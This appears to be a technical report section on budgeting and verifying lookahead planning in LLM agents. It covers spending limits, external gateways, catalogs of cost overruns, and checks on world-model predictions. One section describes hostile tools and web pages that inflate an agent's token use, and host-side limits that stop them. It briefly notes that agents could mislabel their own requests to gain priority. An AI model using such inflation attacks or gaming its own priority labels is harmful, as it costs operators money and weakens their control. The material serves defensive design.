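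Average resource use can mislead because one large call may use up the budget for everything after it. In an example adapted from the paper, a predictable model uses 4 units of budget per task and succeeds 75% of the time. A risky model always succeeds and uses 1 unit in 80% of cases, but 9 in the other 20%. It uses only 2.6 units on average, so it looks better on both resource use and success rate. With a budget of 7.5 units and three tasks left, however, starting with the predictable model solves 2.55 tasks on average, compared with 2.44 for starting with the risky one. With only one task left, the risky model is better because no later tasks need the budget.

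On a benchmark of 36,497 questions, the team compared its cautious estimates with predictions of the average cost. The cautious estimates raised the total score by 8% with a budget of $5, but lowered it by about 1% with a budget of $40.

Refusing some calls also let the system complete more work. It retries a failed task only if the expected benefit is large enough, and the threshold rises with each failure and with overspending. On a set of difficult science questions with a budget of five cents, the full system solved an average of 129.7 questions, compared with 63 without this rule. With 30 cents, the gap narrowed to 246 versus 223.

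These results show that cautious estimates can work better than averages when the budget is small, but Qin and colleagues didn't compare them with worst-case reservations. Their system allows a first attempt whenever any money remains, so one call can still exceed the budget. The estimates also need data from earlier calls, and the experiments didn't count the cost of collecting it. With the finest division into intervals, the real cost exceeded the estimate more often than intended on one of the two question sets.

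#### Priority for irreversible decisions

An operator can accept some refusals but make sure they fall on the least important decisions. Clearing a cache is easy to recover from, while switching a live shop to an outdated database could lose orders permanently. With 500 steps available, the policy could reserve 342 for irreversible decisions, leaving 158 for requests about reversible ones, enough for eight one-step searches.

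HiveMind has priority levels, but they don't depend on whether an action is reversible, and its experiments didn't test them separately. None of the other systems described here tests priority for irreversible actions either. The benefit of such priority would depend on how often irreversible decisions come up, since the steps reserved for them go unused the rest of the time. The operator should decide which operations count as irreversible, because an agent that labels its own requests could give all of them priority.

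## Hard limits on a running planner

An admission policy might approve a search of 342 simulated steps, but a bug in the planner could make the search run for 34,000. A hard limit ends the search at step 342 regardless of what the planner does. Enforcing the limit requires only a count of the resources the planner has used so far. The operator has to decide what to count, where to keep the counter, and what the agent should do when the search reaches the limit.

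### What each limit leaves open

Operators can limit a planner's depth, simulated steps, tokens, running time, memory, parallel calls or spending. A planner can stay within any one of these limits and still use far too much of something else. The table uses the running example, in which a simulated step normally takes nine seconds, uses 2,000 tokens and costs $0.002.

| Limit | A case that slips past it |
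|---|---|
| Depth: 2 steps ahead | The language model proposes 60 operations at each state instead of 6. The tree has 32,580 simulated steps and costs $65. |
| Simulated steps: 500 | Each step uses 40,000 tokens because the model rereads long logs. The search costs $20 instead of $1. |
| Tokens: 1 million | The planner runs a command in a sandbox, which uses no tokens, and the command never finishes. |
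| Time: 10 minutes | The planner makes 1,000 calls at once. It completes about 66,000 steps and spends $132. |
| Memory: 16 GB | One rollout goes around a loop forever and stores only its current state. |
| Parallel calls: 5 | The planner keeps five calls running all day. It makes 48,000 of them and spends $96. |
| Money: $1 | The planner runs 500 steps one after another, and the customers wait 75 minutes. |

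Together, a $1 limit and a ten-minute limit would stop all seven cases. The other limits are still useful because a planner can fill a machine's memory or overload a shared service well within ten minutes. Software can also enforce a limit on simulated steps by counting calls exactly, without relying on prices or a provider's usage figures.

Some operators limit an agent's steps instead of its spending. *Token Budgets* reports a test of this with an agent that kept retrying after an error, with a spending cap of $0.0054. In AutoGen, a framework for building agents, the agent was limited to four turns, which cost 32% of the cap with GPT-4o mini and 908% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In CrewAI, another framework, a limit of five iterations let Haiku reach 1,395% of the cap.

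CrewAI's limit never took effect with Llama 3.3 70B because the model wrote malformed tool calls, and all ten runs ended in errors before the counter reached five. A counter should include failed attempts, since the operator may have to pay for those too.

#### One step limit, different models

The same step limit can also be more than enough for one model and far too low for another. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied outdated or contradictory information. Each step was a real action rather than a simulated one, and the usual limit was 20 steps per task.

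| Model | Tasks that reached the limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.2% | 3.0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps by repeating tool calls, and more reasoning made this worse. At its lowest reasoning setting, it solved 13.5% of the tasks.

A model can also reach the limit because it needs more steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 12.8% of the tasks with a limit of 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. The longer runs reduced its cost per solved task by 21%, presumably because fewer of them ended before the work was finished. Claude Opus 5 gained less than two percentage points from extra steps. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in the main test, 28.7%, but it averaged 26.1 steps per task, so it apparently had a higher limit than the others.

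An operator who sees many runs reach the limit can raise it on a sample of tasks. If the success rate rises, the old limit was too low. If the runs cost more but don't succeed more often, the agent is probably repeating steps without making progress.

### Why the counter sits outside the agent

An agent that keeps its own count of the resources it has used can lose that count. It may drop a count kept in the prompt when it summarizes a long history, and a mistaken command may overwrite a count kept in a file the agent can edit. A restart may reset the count to zero, and a new sub-agent may start its own. An agent in a loop is also a poor judge of whether to continue.

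The usual solution is to give the agent no access keys. A separate program, often called a gateway, holds the keys and makes every call for it. The gateway can count the calls and refuse any that exceed the limit, regardless of the agent's own estimate of its remaining budget.

The gateway has to check the budget before it sends a call. *Token Budgets* compared software that reserves the money before each call with tools that add up the cost after the call returns. With a cap of two cents, the tools overspent in all 30 runs, while the software that reserved the money first never did. A lookahead planner could overspend by much more. If it sends all 324 calls of its second layer at once, a counter that updates only when answers arrive could let them all through.

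Companies can also set spending caps with providers. As of 2026, OpenAI offers them for a whole organization and Anthropic for a workspace, and Amazon's Bedrock service can cut off access when spending passes a threshold. An agent's code can't get around these caps, but they generally can't limit one agent among several or the total across different providers. A company's monthly cap also wouldn't stop one incident agent from spending the whole amount in an afternoon.

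### A catalog of budget overruns

*Token Budgets* also catalogs 63 confirmed budget overruns by language agents between 2023 and 2026. Khan found them in GitHub reports from 21 popular agent projects that either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about excessive cost. Khan searched the reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which a developer acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature and 5 borderline cases.

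Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause. Three of the eight groups closely resemble what could go wrong in a lookahead planner:

| Cause | Entries | What it could look like in a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | The planner keeps simulating an action that fails |
| Growing context | 13 | Each simulated step rereads a longer history |
| Delegation to many sub-agents | 11 | Several planners spend from one budget at once |

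These counts are approximate because one incident can have several causes. A second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

One user reported the largest single loss, about $2,150, which dominates the catalog's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in the feature that condenses its history. In a third case, a component that monitored an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a language model in a single call.

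Developers fixed some of these bugs within a day or two. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but this is expected because the collection includes only overruns.

The catalog doesn't measure how often agents overspend. Khan selected projects partly because they had cost problems, and the catalog leaves out closed products and incidents that nobody reported publicly. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found possible cases in 12 of them. That result isn't a failure rate either, because only one person judged the cases, often from partial evidence, and nobody knows how many runs went well.

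The catalog also covers agent spending in general, not just lookahead. Khan's experiments used agents stuck in retry loops, not planners that expand a tree of options. Similar failures seem likely in a lookahead planner because it makes the same sort of calls in much larger numbers, but this is an inference.

### How a spending cap can fail

#### A counter without a lock

Khan measured what happens without budget reservations, using three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent checked the balance, made a call that cost 23 units, and then recorded the cost. In all 30 runs, all three checked the balance before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units.

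In another version, a lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve an estimated 31 units. The first call went ahead, but the remaining balance was too small for the other two. None of these 30 runs overspent.

The runs were almost identical because Khan used the model's most predictable setting, so the result shows how the error works but not how often it occurs in practice. When Khan varied the budget, the version without a lock overspent exactly when three calls cost more than the budget. Such a bug can stay hidden for months if the budget is generous, then appear when someone lowers the budget or adds a sub-agent.

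Khan's own software uses the programming language Rust to catch this mistake earlier. A program doesn't compile if two sub-agents try to spend the same budget value. The locked Python counter protected the budget equally well, and four lines of Python were enough for a single agent. The Rust version's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

#### Estimates that are too high

Khan's default method sets the reserve for each call by estimating the input size from the number of bytes in the request, multiplying by a safety margin and allowing for the longest permitted answer. It typically reserved 4 to 6 times the actual cost.

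High reservations limit how many calls can run at once. If a $0.002 step reserves $0.01, a $1 budget covers only 100 steps at a time, so the planner can't run all 324 steps of the second layer in parallel.

A method that learned from earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens with the provider's tokenizer brought it close to the actual cost, but took an extra 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Over a 342-step search that runs one step at a time, this adds five to ten minutes.

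#### Costs that the counter can't see

Khan's guarantee doesn't hold for models that reason at length before they answer. Providers charge for this hidden reasoning, but according to *Token Budgets* the usual cap on output length doesn't limit it. The hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. A simulated step with a 300-token answer could use another 1,500 to 15,000 tokens, while the running example allows 2,000 for the whole step. Where a provider offers a separate limit on reasoning, an operator should set it and include the full limit in each reservation.

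The counter can also receive wrong figures. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the tokens it charged for. Of 1,000 sessions, 666 went over budget, by an average of 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth of the tokens, every session went over, by an average of 138%. In that case, checking the count against the real bill after every third call reduced the number of overspent sessions to 593 and the average excess to 23%. Outside the simulation, users of one agent framework have reported missing or incorrect usage figures at least four times.

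### Inputs that inflate an agent's work

A hostile website or tool can deliberately cause an overrun by returning much more text than a task needs, or feedback that leads the agent to keep trying. The agent may still finish its task, so the operator might not notice the overrun until the bill arrives.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, includes this problem under "unbounded consumption". That risk ranks sixth of ten in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The security company Invicti reports that it ranked tenth in the previous edition, and that the new entry emphasizes reasoning models and cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends very little to make the operator spend a lot.

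Lookahead could increase that asymmetry. Suppose a web page adds 10,000 tokens to the agent's history, and the language model rereads them 342 times during a two-step search. The search then uses 3.4 million extra tokens and costs $4.10 instead of $0.68.

#### Four limits before every call

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied tool results that stay in an agent's history, where the operator pays for them again with every later call. The most expensive hostile session in the tests would have cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary one. The agents sometimes stopped early by themselves, but this varied too much between runs to serve as protection.

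Deleting old tool results would remove the repeated charge, but agents often need them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents that lost them solved only two with either of the two models tested. When ordinary code instead replaced each old result with a short summary of facts, the agents solved 10 tasks with one model and 11 with the other.

Summaries don't limit how many calls an agent makes, so the team added four limits. The host, the program that runs the agent, checks them before sending the next call. The table shows the medium settings.

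| What the host limits | Medium setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or 2,000 if the growth is also more than three times the size of the first input |
| Tool calls | 3 per turn, 5 turns in a row and 15 in total |
| Spending | $0.10 |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks with lenient, medium and strict settings, and the limits stopped every attack at all three. The growth limit did the most to stop attacks early. Without it, most types of attack ran for two to four more turns and cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit applied. The researchers also built attacks that grew too slowly to trigger it, but the other three limits caught those. Recordings can't show how an attacker would respond to being blocked, so these results are weaker evidence than a live test would be.

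Strict limits can also stop legitimate work. In one test, the medium limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 ordinary workflows, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. The team removed those interruptions by making the rule on consecutive turns depend on how fast the history was growing, although the spending cap still stopped seven workflows.

The team then tested a spending cap that rises as the agent makes progress. The agent starts with $0.10, and the host raises the cap to $0.13 and later $0.16 after verifying that the task has reached milestones. The agent's own reports of progress don't count. This version solved 22 of 24 tasks, while one with a fixed cap of $0.10 solved 13. The comparison doesn't show how much the milestones helped, because the agent with the rising cap could spend up to 60% more. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have solved as many tasks, but it would also have made the extra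 $0.06 available to a hostile tool from the start.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71 contained a recognizable safeguard of any of these four types, and none contained all four. These limits belong in the host, but the repositories hold tool servers and connection code, so the scan doesn't show how many agents run without the limits.

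#### Budgets that can't be renewed

A budget gives little protection if an agent receives a new one after every failure. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each subtask receives its budget only once. Before the run, the host loads a fixed set of subtasks and their dependency order. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't create new ones. Restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget, and the host opens the next subtask only after checking the result of the previous one in the business's own records.

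The host bases each subtask's budget on earlier runs without attacks. The budget must cover the peak combined amount used and reserved at any one time, which can exceed the subtask's total use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls, and each reserves 4,000 tokens but uses only 1,000. The subtask uses 3,000 tokens in total, but it needs a budget of 6,000 because it has already used 2,000 when it reserves 4,000 for the third call. The host takes a high estimate of this peak from the earlier runs, or the first call's reservation if that is larger, and adds a margin.

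A gateway handles every call to a model or tool. It reserves part of the budget before the call, charges the actual use afterward, and checks the result before the agent sees it. Many tools use no tokens, so the gateway separately limits how often they run, how long they take and how much text they return.

The host also sets aside part of the total budget as a recovery pool. If a subtask runs out of tokens, gets stuck or meets a temporary fault, the host freezes it and finds out which operations took effect. It may then let the agent continue from the last verified state with tokens from the pool. All subtasks share this pool, and nothing can refill it. If it holds 200,000 of a run's 1 million tokens, recovery can't use more than 200,000 tokens, no matter how many interruptions occur. The host also limits the number of recovery attempts in the whole run.

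Chen's team compared the system with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets, gateway or recovery pool, using customer-service and similar tasks. Without attacks, both agents solved 76% of the tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, and the protected agent used 0.2% more tokens. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Type of attack | Tokens without protection | Tokens with protection | Change in tasks solved |
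|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Unneeded text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The protection saved the most tokens when tool results were oversized. A simple limit on the length of those results might account for much of the saving, but the researchers didn't test it separately. The protection saved only 5% when errors were repeated.

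With the recovery pool, the agents solved between 55% and 64% of the tasks under attack, averaged over all attack strengths, compared with 21% to 31% without it. One-time budgets alone would therefore have prevented most tasks from finishing. The agents used less than 40% of the pool on average.

The system needs a list of subtasks in advance and a reliable way to verify each one. Both are realistic for processing a refund but harder to provide for diagnosing an unfamiliar outage. The system's guarantee also assumes that no attacker has taken over the host or the gateway.

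### What the agent does at the limit

If a limit simply shuts the planner down, the agent may have no decision in the middle of an incident. Frameworks have sometimes neglected this case. *Token Budgets* quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, who admitted that the SDK had no good way to end a run that exceeded its turn limit.

If the host warns the planner before it reaches the limit, the planner can stop opening new branches and complete the comparison it has begun. With a limit of 500 simulated steps, the warning might come at step 400. The count should include calls already under way, because the operator pays for them even if the planner never uses the answers.

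When a planner reaches its limit, it should return the best plan it has so far. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must submit one of its stored answers when it has used all its model calls, so it doesn't have to produce a new one. The newest answer isn't always the best, because a revision can introduce an error into a correct solution. A planner should therefore store a quality estimate with each plan.

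If the web-service agent reaches its 500-step limit during a three-step search, it should use the result of its completed two-step search, as an anytime planner would, and record that the limit stopped the longer search early.

If no search has finished, the agent needs a default action that the operator chose in advance. Doing nothing isn't always safe. Collecting more logs is harmless when the website is slightly slow, but not during an outage that costs $50 a minute. A good default, such as clearing the cache, is easy to recover from and doesn't depend on the planner's unfinished estimates.

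Decisions that the agent can't reverse should go to a person. The agent should hand over its best plan, how much of its budget it has used, and a list of any operations whose outcome is unknown, so that the person doesn't repeat one that has already taken effect. The person may raise the limit, but the agent shouldn't be able to. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which developers and users may tighten the limits that a company sets but may not loosen them.

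An interrupted agent can also leave files locked and sub-agents running. Even without an interruption, the best models in the tests by Lai and colleagues failed more than 58% of closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing over a task. The host should therefore release the locks, stop the sub-agents and cancel any waiting calls itself.

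## Checking simulated results before acting on them

A planner can stay within all its resource limits and still recommend a plan that fails. Before the agent acts, software can test the simulated outcome for five problems. An outcome that passes one of these tests can still fail the others, so the planner should record each test's result separately instead of merging them into one confidence score.

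| Problem | Test | Example from the web service |
|---|---|---|
| The rollout stopped early | Record how every rollout ended | A rollout looks cheap because its later costs are missing |
| The predicted state is impossible | Apply rules written in ordinary code | Seven servers are running, but the company owns six |
| The model doesn't know this kind of situation | Compare the predictions of several models | Five models predict five different loading times |
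| The model's predictions don't match reality | Compare the last prediction with the real outcome | Clearing the cache should have helped but didn't |
| The result is out of date | Give it an expiry time | Traffic doubled after the agent started planning |

### Unfinished rollouts

Suppose the web-service agent simulates a switch to the standby database, and a call limit ends the rollout after $40 of losses. A completed rollout of a restart shows $60 of losses. The two totals aren't comparable, because the $40 leaves out any losses from the steps that weren't simulated. A rollout that ends at the planner's chosen horizon avoids this problem if it includes a leaf value for the later steps.

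Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-ACT*, give cut-off rollouts a label of their own. Their program learns to guide a SAT solver, which determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The solver repeatedly picks a variable and gives it a value. To find out which picks are good, the team starts separate rollouts from the same solver state with the same budget. It labels each one "SAT" (a solution exists), "UNSAT" (none exists) or "incomplete", and then compares the picks in pairs:

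- A finished rollout beats an incomplete one. The team never compares incomplete rollouts on cost.
- Between two finished rollouts, one wins if it is at least as good on four measures of search effort and better on at least one.
- A finished rollout also wins if it reached its answer more directly after the pick.
- If these rules conflict, or none of them separates the two picks, the pair stays unranked.

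A network trained on these comparisons then guides the solver without running any rollouts. It reduced search effort on all three formula families in the main tests.

Preferring finished rollouts makes sense for a solver because "SAT" and "UNSAT" are both useful answers. A rollout of the web service might finish early because the site crashed, so its planner would need to label rollouts that end in a repair separately from those that end in failure.

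### Impossible states

Rules are easiest to apply when the world model returns a structured record. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues note that free text does little to keep a prediction consistent, while structured states show an action's conditions and effects in a form that software can verify. The web-service agent could ask for the number of servers, the active database and the error rate as separate fields instead of a paragraph.

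Ordinary code can reject predictions that break known rules, such as one in which two databases accept orders at once or a restart changes the installed release. This check uses no tokens, so the planner can run it on every simulated step. But a false prediction can still pass. For example, restarting a program doesn't repair a memory leak in its code, but a prediction that it did would break no rule.

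### Unfamiliar situations

A learned world model returns a prediction even for situations unlike anything in its training data. To detect this, a designer can train several models and measure how much they disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for M models:

u = (1/M) × Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Here fₘ(s, a) is model m's prediction for action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the average prediction. Suppose five models predict loading times of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 seconds after a restart. The disagreement is 0.004. If they predict 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 seconds after a database switch, it is 5.2.

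A planner can use the disagreement among its prediction networks in several ways. The method in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ends a rollout when the disagreement among five networks passes a fixed threshold. MOPO, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes, subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward in proportion to the disagreement. *UNIQ* (2026) mentions a stricter method that forbids states with high disagreement.

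Training five models takes more computation than training one. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) instead draws several random futures from a single model and measures their spread. But this spread can come from real chance as well as from gaps in what the model has learned. A restart with truly unpredictable results would produce a wide spread, and so look unfamiliar, even if the model had learned it well.

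Disagreement is least informative about error when actions are unusual. A planner most needs it for these actions, because a wide search will try many of them. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and actual error when actions resembled normal task behavior, but only 0.027 when they were random.

Models' uncertainty estimates can be far too low. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested independently trained models on predictions 100 steps ahead. The true outcome should have fallen within the models' predicted range 68% of the time, but it did so only 15% of the time. An operator should therefore set the threshold from errors measured on real outcomes rather than from the models' uncorrected uncertainty estimates.

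### Comparing predictions with real outcomes

After each real action, an agent can test its world model by comparing the predicted outcome with the actual one. This takes little extra computation because the agent already has both. Gao and colleagues' network-repair agent does this with security alerts. One surprise is weak evidence against the model, since an outcome with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but a run of surprises suggests that the remaining predictions are unreliable too.

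Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, use past outcomes to decide what an agent should remember. Their agent, LWM-Planner, works as follows:

1. After each attempt at a task, a language model reads the record and proposes short facts, such as the location of a hole in a frozen lake.
2. The software replays the attempt and predicts each next step with the proposed fact in the prompt.
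3. It keeps the fact only if the prediction error falls.
4. If an observation in the next attempt contradicts the fact, the software deletes it.

The planner then includes the surviving facts whenever it proposes actions, simulates them or estimates a leaf value. With four actions per state and a horizon of three, a full search takes 169 calls unless the agent can reuse stored answers: 84 to simulate steps, 21 to propose actions and 64 to estimate leaf values.

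On a text version of the frozen lake, LWM-Planner earned an average total reward of 31.8. An agent with the facts but no lookahead earned 20.2, and a standard reason-then-act agent earned −265.2. Tree of Thoughts, which searches without the facts, earned −56.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the facts. The benefit of lookahead is less certain, because LWM-Planner's result had a margin of error of about 20 points.

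The filter can accept a coincidence because it tests each fact on the same attempt it came from. If the website happened to recover just after the agent cleared the cache, the "fact" that clearing the cache fixes slowness would improve the replayed predictions. Holt and colleagues describe the filter as a heuristic that relies on the model's own predictions, not as a test of cause and effect.

### Reading the real system during a simulation

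A world model can also look up facts before it makes a prediction. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) give a language model read-only access to the real system. To simulate a refund, for example, the model could read the customer's record, find the account, look up the policy for that account, and discover an exception that blocks the refund. The model can make up to six queries per simulated step. It can also run Python code to calculate exact results, such as a document after a text replacement.

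The queries don't change the system, so many rollouts can read it at once. Choosing each query after seeing the last answer also reduces the number of reads. Suppose three lookups lead to the decisive fact, and each one reveals which of ten items to read next. Agentic World Modeling needs at most four reads, while a method that has to choose all its reads in advance may need on the order of 1,000.

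To test Agentic World Modeling, researchers had agents simulate 1, 4 or 16 ways of completing a task, then measured how often the most promising one succeeded in the real test environment. The tasks covered customer service, everyday apps and office work. On average, Agentic World Modeling succeeded 40.07 percentage points more often than SIMIA, which makes each prediction in one call from a description in the prompt. It also beat a world model trained for the purpose by 12.36 points.

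Better predictions made extra search more useful. Going from 1 to 16 candidates raised the average success rate from 48.2% to 67.0% with Agentic World Modeling, but only from 13.2% to 22.8% with SIMIA. Combining several predictions of each step helped further.

Token use stayed close to that of the other methods because a separate sub-agent handled each prediction and returned only a short result. Without these sub-agents, the system used about nine times as many tokens.

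### Results that go out of date

A correct prediction loses its value if the real system changes before the agent acts. Suppose the web service changes in some important way about once an hour, at random times. The chance that an observation is out of date after t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/60). A one-step search takes about three minutes when run in sequence, so the chance is 5%. A two-step search takes 51 minutes, which raises the chance to 57%. Having observations expire after ten minutes would keep the chance to about 15%.

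A single expiry time is crude, because some facts change faster than others. The planner can instead list the facts its plan depends on and check them again just before acting. A plan to switch databases depends on whether the standby copy is up to date, but probably not on how many images are in the cache. If the database accepts conditional commands, the agent can also send a command to switch only if the copy is still current, which prevents the switch if the copy has fallen behind since the last check.

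Agentic World Modeling assumes that the real system stays the same while the simulation reads it. On a live system, another user could change a record between two queries, and the prediction might then combine facts that were never true at the same time.

### Selection bias

A plan can score highest because it is good or because an error raised its score. Suppose a planner compares plans that are all worth $500, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of $100. On average, the highest score will be too high by the amounts below.

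| Plans compared | Average error of the best score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4σ | $642 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | $751 |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | $824 |

The search found nothing better in any of these cases, but the predicted value kept rising. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Running more rollouts per plan reduces the bias by shrinking the error in each score. The planner would need about five times as many rollouts per plan to keep the bias as low when choosing among 1,000 plans as when choosing among eight.

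Real plans differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show how to separate the two parts. If true values have a standard deviation of s and errors have one of e, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average plan is

s² / (s² + e²)

With eight plans and s = e = $100, the winner appears to be $201 better than average, but only half of that lead, about $100, is real. Searching was still worthwhile, but the agent would be wrong to pay $150 to carry out the winning plan instead of an average one.

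If all scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring plan is still the best choice among the candidates. But if some scores are noisier than others, a plan simulated three times can beat one simulated 300 times by luck. The agent can also go wrong when it compares the winning plan's inflated score with a known value, such as that of waiting. In a lookahead tree, the planner takes the highest estimate at every state, so the estimates are biased upward at every level. Averaging over sampled outcomes doesn't remove this bias, because all their values tend to be too high.

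Hu and Tang measured the bias in test scores when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 new ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably improve the final accuracy.

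Scoring the first and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A planner can do the same by estimating the value of its winning plan only from new rollouts with new random seeds. If it rescores ten finalists and again takes the highest score, some of the bias returns.

### Plans that exploit model errors

Fresh rollouts don't help check a result if the world model makes the same mistake in each one. If the model wrongly predicts that restarts fix memory leaks, a planner searching for repairs that use few resources will find that prediction.

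Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in planners for simulated robots and navigation. In one task, called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner refines its action sequences over 30 rounds, as Maes and colleagues' planner does. The team executed the current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. By the end, the planner failed 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round.

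The team traced the failures on Wall to the training data. The images showed the agent moving twice as far as the recorded positions did. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the inconsistency by choosing actions that were too large. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks. The model's own predicted cost was almost useless for identifying failed plans, because the planner had already minimized it.

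The team's remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small second network to estimate the movement between two consecutive predicted states. If this differs from the planned movement, the planner penalizes the plan. The world model predicts only one state for every five actions, so the network estimates the sum of the five. The individual actions can't be recovered from the two states, because five small moves can end in the same place as one large move followed by four pauses.

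| Method on Wall, without replanning | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard planner, 60 rounds | 28% |
| Standard planner, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Standard planner, stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check, 30 rounds | 76% |
| World model retrained on data corrected with the simulator | 82% |

The check added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where the team measured it. Its benefit depended on how much the planner needed it. When the agent could replan on Wall, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. That benchmark also stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. On a pushing task where the planner rarely lost good plans, the check lowered success from 67% to 52%.

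Tian and colleagues therefore recommend testing the planner first. An operator runs it on about 50 problems, executes the plan after every round, and counts the problems that an earlier plan solved but a later one didn't. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, later plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%. The test needs an accurate simulator or another safe place to execute bad plans.

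*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that better training generally cannot remove the problem altogether. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real world. For large sets of policies, the paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all as equal. A weaker definition allows a safe horizon, which the paper derives from Lobel and Parr's bound on model error. The theorem shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but a particular planner may never choose between those two policies.

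### The Cosmos Policy audit

A planner may also gain nothing from choosing among its candidates, even if every simulation runs correctly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* for Cosmos Policy, a video model adapted to control robots. The model generates actions, predicts future images and estimates how valuable the result will be. They tested it in RoboCasa, a collection of simulated household tasks.

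Cosmos Policy proposed eight action sequences at each of 263 states from four tasks. For each candidate, the researchers restored the saved state and executed the first 16 steps. The ordinary policy then took over until the task succeeded or reached 500 steps. Running every candidate, twice each, let the researchers compare the outcome of the model's choice with those of the alternatives.

Choosing the candidate with the highest estimated value lowered success by 1.66 percentage points compared with choosing at random (95% confidence interval: 0.31 to 2.97 points lower). The task of turning on a stove accounted for much of the loss, but success was still 0.77 points lower without it.

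Even choosing the candidate with the best actual outcome gained little. When the researchers scored it on the same runs they had used to pick it, it beat random choice by 7.1 points. Correcting for this selection bias reduced the gain to 1.40 points, with an interval from −0.25 to 3.40 when they resampled whole episodes.

There was little to gain because all eight candidates had the same outcome in 215 of the 263 states (82%). The candidates proposed different movements, but the differences rarely affected success. One candidate succeeded twice while another failed twice in only 20 states, and chance alone would produce about 15 such states.

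The team also tried to make the model faster. Removing 47.9% of the calculations in its main network sped up a complete decision by a factor of 1.15, below the target of 1.5. Encoding and decoding images, which the cuts didn't affect, took more than half the time. A further experiment on adjusting computation to the situation was inconclusive. The team didn't run the full version because a trial with 16 states showed that noise would probably hide any effect.

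#### A silent rendering fault

The simulator sometimes gave the robot corrupted camera images without reporting an error. When RoboCasa resets a task, it creates a new simulation while the old one may still be in memory. If the computer later deletes the old simulation, it can damage the graphics memory of the new one. The robot then receives frozen, tiled or noisy images.

| How the robot chose its actions | Episodes with corrupted images |
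|---|---|
| One direct proposal | 8 of 1,200 (0.67%) |
| Best of eight direct proposals | 0 of 40 |
| Planning with separate predictions of future states and values | up to 65% |

A researcher comparing direct control with planning could easily blame the planner for failures that the images caused. The selection results above don't have this problem because the team used only data with verified images.

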